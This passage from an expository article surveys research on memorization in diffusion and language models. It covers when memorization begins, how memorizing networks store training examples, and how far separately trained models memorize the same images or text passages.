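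Favero and colleagues then trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and compared their outputs throughout training. Before memorization began, the models generated nearly identical images from the same noise. Afterwards, their images grew steadily less alike and closer to each model's own training set. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of fully trained networks that saw different amounts of data, because here the same two networks first generate similar images and then increasingly different ones as they overfit.

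The number of training steps before memorization began was roughly proportional to the number of training images. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern in a diffusion model for text. They explain it by splitting what the network could learn into two parts. The first describes the true distribution and is the same for every training set drawn from it. The second pulls sharply towards each training image. In a simplified model, the time needed to learn the first part doesn't depend on the size of the training set, while the time needed to learn the second grows at least in proportion to it.

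Later work supports the proportional rule. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) measured the onset in diffusion transformers and in GPT models, which predict text one piece at a time, and found that it grew as training set size raised to a power between about 1.0 and 1.1. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) likewise found that the interval between learning to generate good images and memorizing the training set widens as the set grows.

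Larger networks memorize their training data sooner. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network with 4,096-unit layers memorized more than 95% of its training examples within 4,000 passes through the data, while one with 256-unit layers had memorized barely 10% after 100,000 passes. The networks were more likely to memorize typical examples. If two networks tend to memorize the same ones, they should copy many of the same images even before either has memorized the whole set.

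*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) found that larger networks needed more training data before they switched from memorizing images to generating new ones. Around that point, networks of all sizes briefly produced many "spurious patterns", a term from the theory of associative memory for stable outputs that match no stored example. The distorted faces that Kadkhodaie and colleagues saw with 1,000 images may be related.

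A diffusion model can overfit without copying its training images. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked a model trained on 1,024 faces. The model began to overfit after 45,000 steps, when its loss on held-out faces reached its lowest point and started to rise. By 65,000 steps, it pulled noisy versions of its training images inwards more strongly than noisy versions of other images. The first copy appeared at 90,000 steps, and copies did not exceed 1% of the output until 155,000. The period between the start of overfitting and the first copy is the closest counterpart to ordinary overfitting in a classifier. Comparing pairs of models during this period would show whether they become less alike as soon as they overfit or only once they begin to copy.

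### How memorizing networks store examples

Memorizing networks can share an internal form even when they have stored different examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a denoiser with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are well separated, the training loss has a local minimum at which each training image has its own hidden unit, whose weights are a scaled copy of the image. A noisy training image then activates one unit strongly and the others hardly at all.

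With plenty of data and relatively few units, there is another kind of local minimum, where the weights capture the main directions in which groups of similar images vary. An image then activates many units moderately. Trained networks matched the descriptions of both kinds of minimum. The training faces were visible in the weights of a network trained on five faces, while a network trained on 10,000 faces had learned general patterns.

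The same difference appeared in large image generators. Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how unevenly an image activated a chosen layer, using the standard deviation across its units, and tested how well this number alone separated memorized images from newly generated ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the scores were 0.987 for Stable Diffusion, 0.995 for a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.998 for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

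Uneven activation is thus a sign of memorized images in several models, but it doesn't make the models alike. Two networks that have memorized separate sets store different images in their weights. If they have memorized the same set, they may store a given image in different units, but CKA ignores the order of units, so in the idealized case it would be 1 on the training images.

A model can also memorize some images and generalize on others. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that images repeated many times in the training data can have dedicated units while the remaining units learn general patterns. Two large models trained on the same collection could therefore share both the repeated images they memorized and the general patterns they learned from the rest.

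Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found a more geometric form of storage in much smaller networks. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, or features, nearly all of them zero, and the hidden layer had only two units. The network computed

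h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the input, h its position in the two-dimensional hidden layer and x′ the reconstruction.

With few training examples, the hidden layer placed them at the corners of a regular polygon, such as a hexagon for six examples. With many examples, the network represented five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. With intermediate numbers of examples, the arrangement was irregular, and the average test loss over four random training sets rose to a peak before it fell. This is double descent without label noise, where the unavoidable error comes from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers.

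The overfitted autoencoders place their stored examples at the corners of a polygon, but which examples they store depends on the training set. If two networks each store six examples from different training sets, both arrange them in a hexagon, but the networks may respond differently to a new input.

Two training runs on the same examples could produce networks with different hidden layers, even if both networks reproduce those examples. If the examples are equally long and at right angles to one another, nothing favours one order around the polygon over another. Six examples can go around a hexagon in 60 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. If two networks differ only by a swap of two neighbouring examples, their CKA on those six examples is 0.72.

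Henighan and colleagues chose a setting that would make the effect extreme, and they think their account of memorization is probably too simple for real models. Two outside researchers repeated the experiments. Adam Jermyn found the same three stages, but the irregular stage began at about 100 examples instead of 700, and the last at 20,000 instead of 5,000. Marius Hobbhahn used a tenth as many features and also found double descent and very similar arrangements.

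Jermyn also repeated individual examples in otherwise large training sets. An example that appeared often enough replaced one of the five general features, and with more than five such examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features. As with the duplicated images above, the data determined which examples the network memorized.

### Whether language models memorize the same passages

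By the usual strict definition, a language model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce the rest word for word when given the beginning. A model that has memorized passages isn't necessarily overfitted, since it may predict new text about as well as its training text. But comparing what several models have memorized still shows whether random initialization affects which details they store.

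van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released a collection of models well suited to such a comparison. It contains ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size used the same text but different starting weights and a different shuffling of the documents. The researchers left memorization to future work and instead compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. They suspect that the early peak arose because all the models at first chose the same wrong default answers.

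Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million weights. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues divided training into phases according to statistics of the weights, such as their average size and spread. Long before their accuracy dropped, both outliers had entered one phase too early and missed the usual transition to the next. The two runs failed in a similar way despite their different random starts, but the cause was unstable training rather than overfitting.

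In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found 151,598 training sequences that it completed word for word. Each sequence was 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model had to produce the second half from the first. The researchers then removed these sequences from the training data and trained five new models from scratch on the same remaining text. The new models still completed about 41% of the removed sequences.

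The researchers repeated this with stricter filters that also removed text sharing 20 or 10 consecutive tokens with a sequence. The table shows how many sequences each run completed, both as a count and as a percentage of the first run's total.

| Text removed before retraining | Run 1 | Runs 1 and 2 | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 60,742 | 49,606 (82%) | 34,185 (56%) |
| Text sharing 20 tokens | 12,066 | 8,916 (74%) | 5,897 (49%) |
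| Text sharing 10 tokens | 3,923 | 3,330 (85%) | 2,666 (68%) |

The overlap is far above chance, although Liu and colleagues describe it as not very high because each run completed a different set. If each run with the mildest filter had completed a random selection of the 151,598 sequences, the first two would have shared about 25,400 and all five about 1,800. The training data therefore determine most of what these models complete, and many of the remaining cases depend on the training run.

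These exact sequences were missing from the training data, so they are not typical memorized text. The models completed many of them because near-duplicates remained, and others because the text follows an obvious pattern, such as a list of consecutive years. Such patterns would raise the overlap without any memorization. The figures may therefore differ for passages that remain in the training data.

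*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) compared memorized training examples more directly by training a small classifier to distinguish positive from negative film reviews three times, each with a different random seed. For each run, it ranked the training examples by self-influence, an estimate of how much the model's prediction for an example depends on having trained on that example. The correlations between the three rankings were 0.98 to 0.99. The runs thus relied on memorization for nearly the same examples, although this doesn't show that they would make the same mistakes on new reviews.

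Language models from different companies can memorize the same passages. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), three such models, after fine-tuning, reproduced nearly the same parts of copyrighted books. Because the output varies between attempts, two batches from the same model had a word-by-word Jaccard overlap of only 0.65 to 0.69. The overlap between different models was 90% to 97% of the same-model overlap. The companies don't share random seeds, but their training collections probably contain many of the same books.

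Repetition in the training data explains part of this agreement. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that, in the StarCoder family of models, memorized sequences were generally more frequent than partly memorized ones, which were more frequent than the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), the passages that models of every size had memorized were mostly code snippets and heavily duplicated texts such as software licences. The largest model in that study, with 6 billion weights, still failed to reproduce some sequences that occurred thousands of times, though many of its attempts differed from the original only in unimportant characters.
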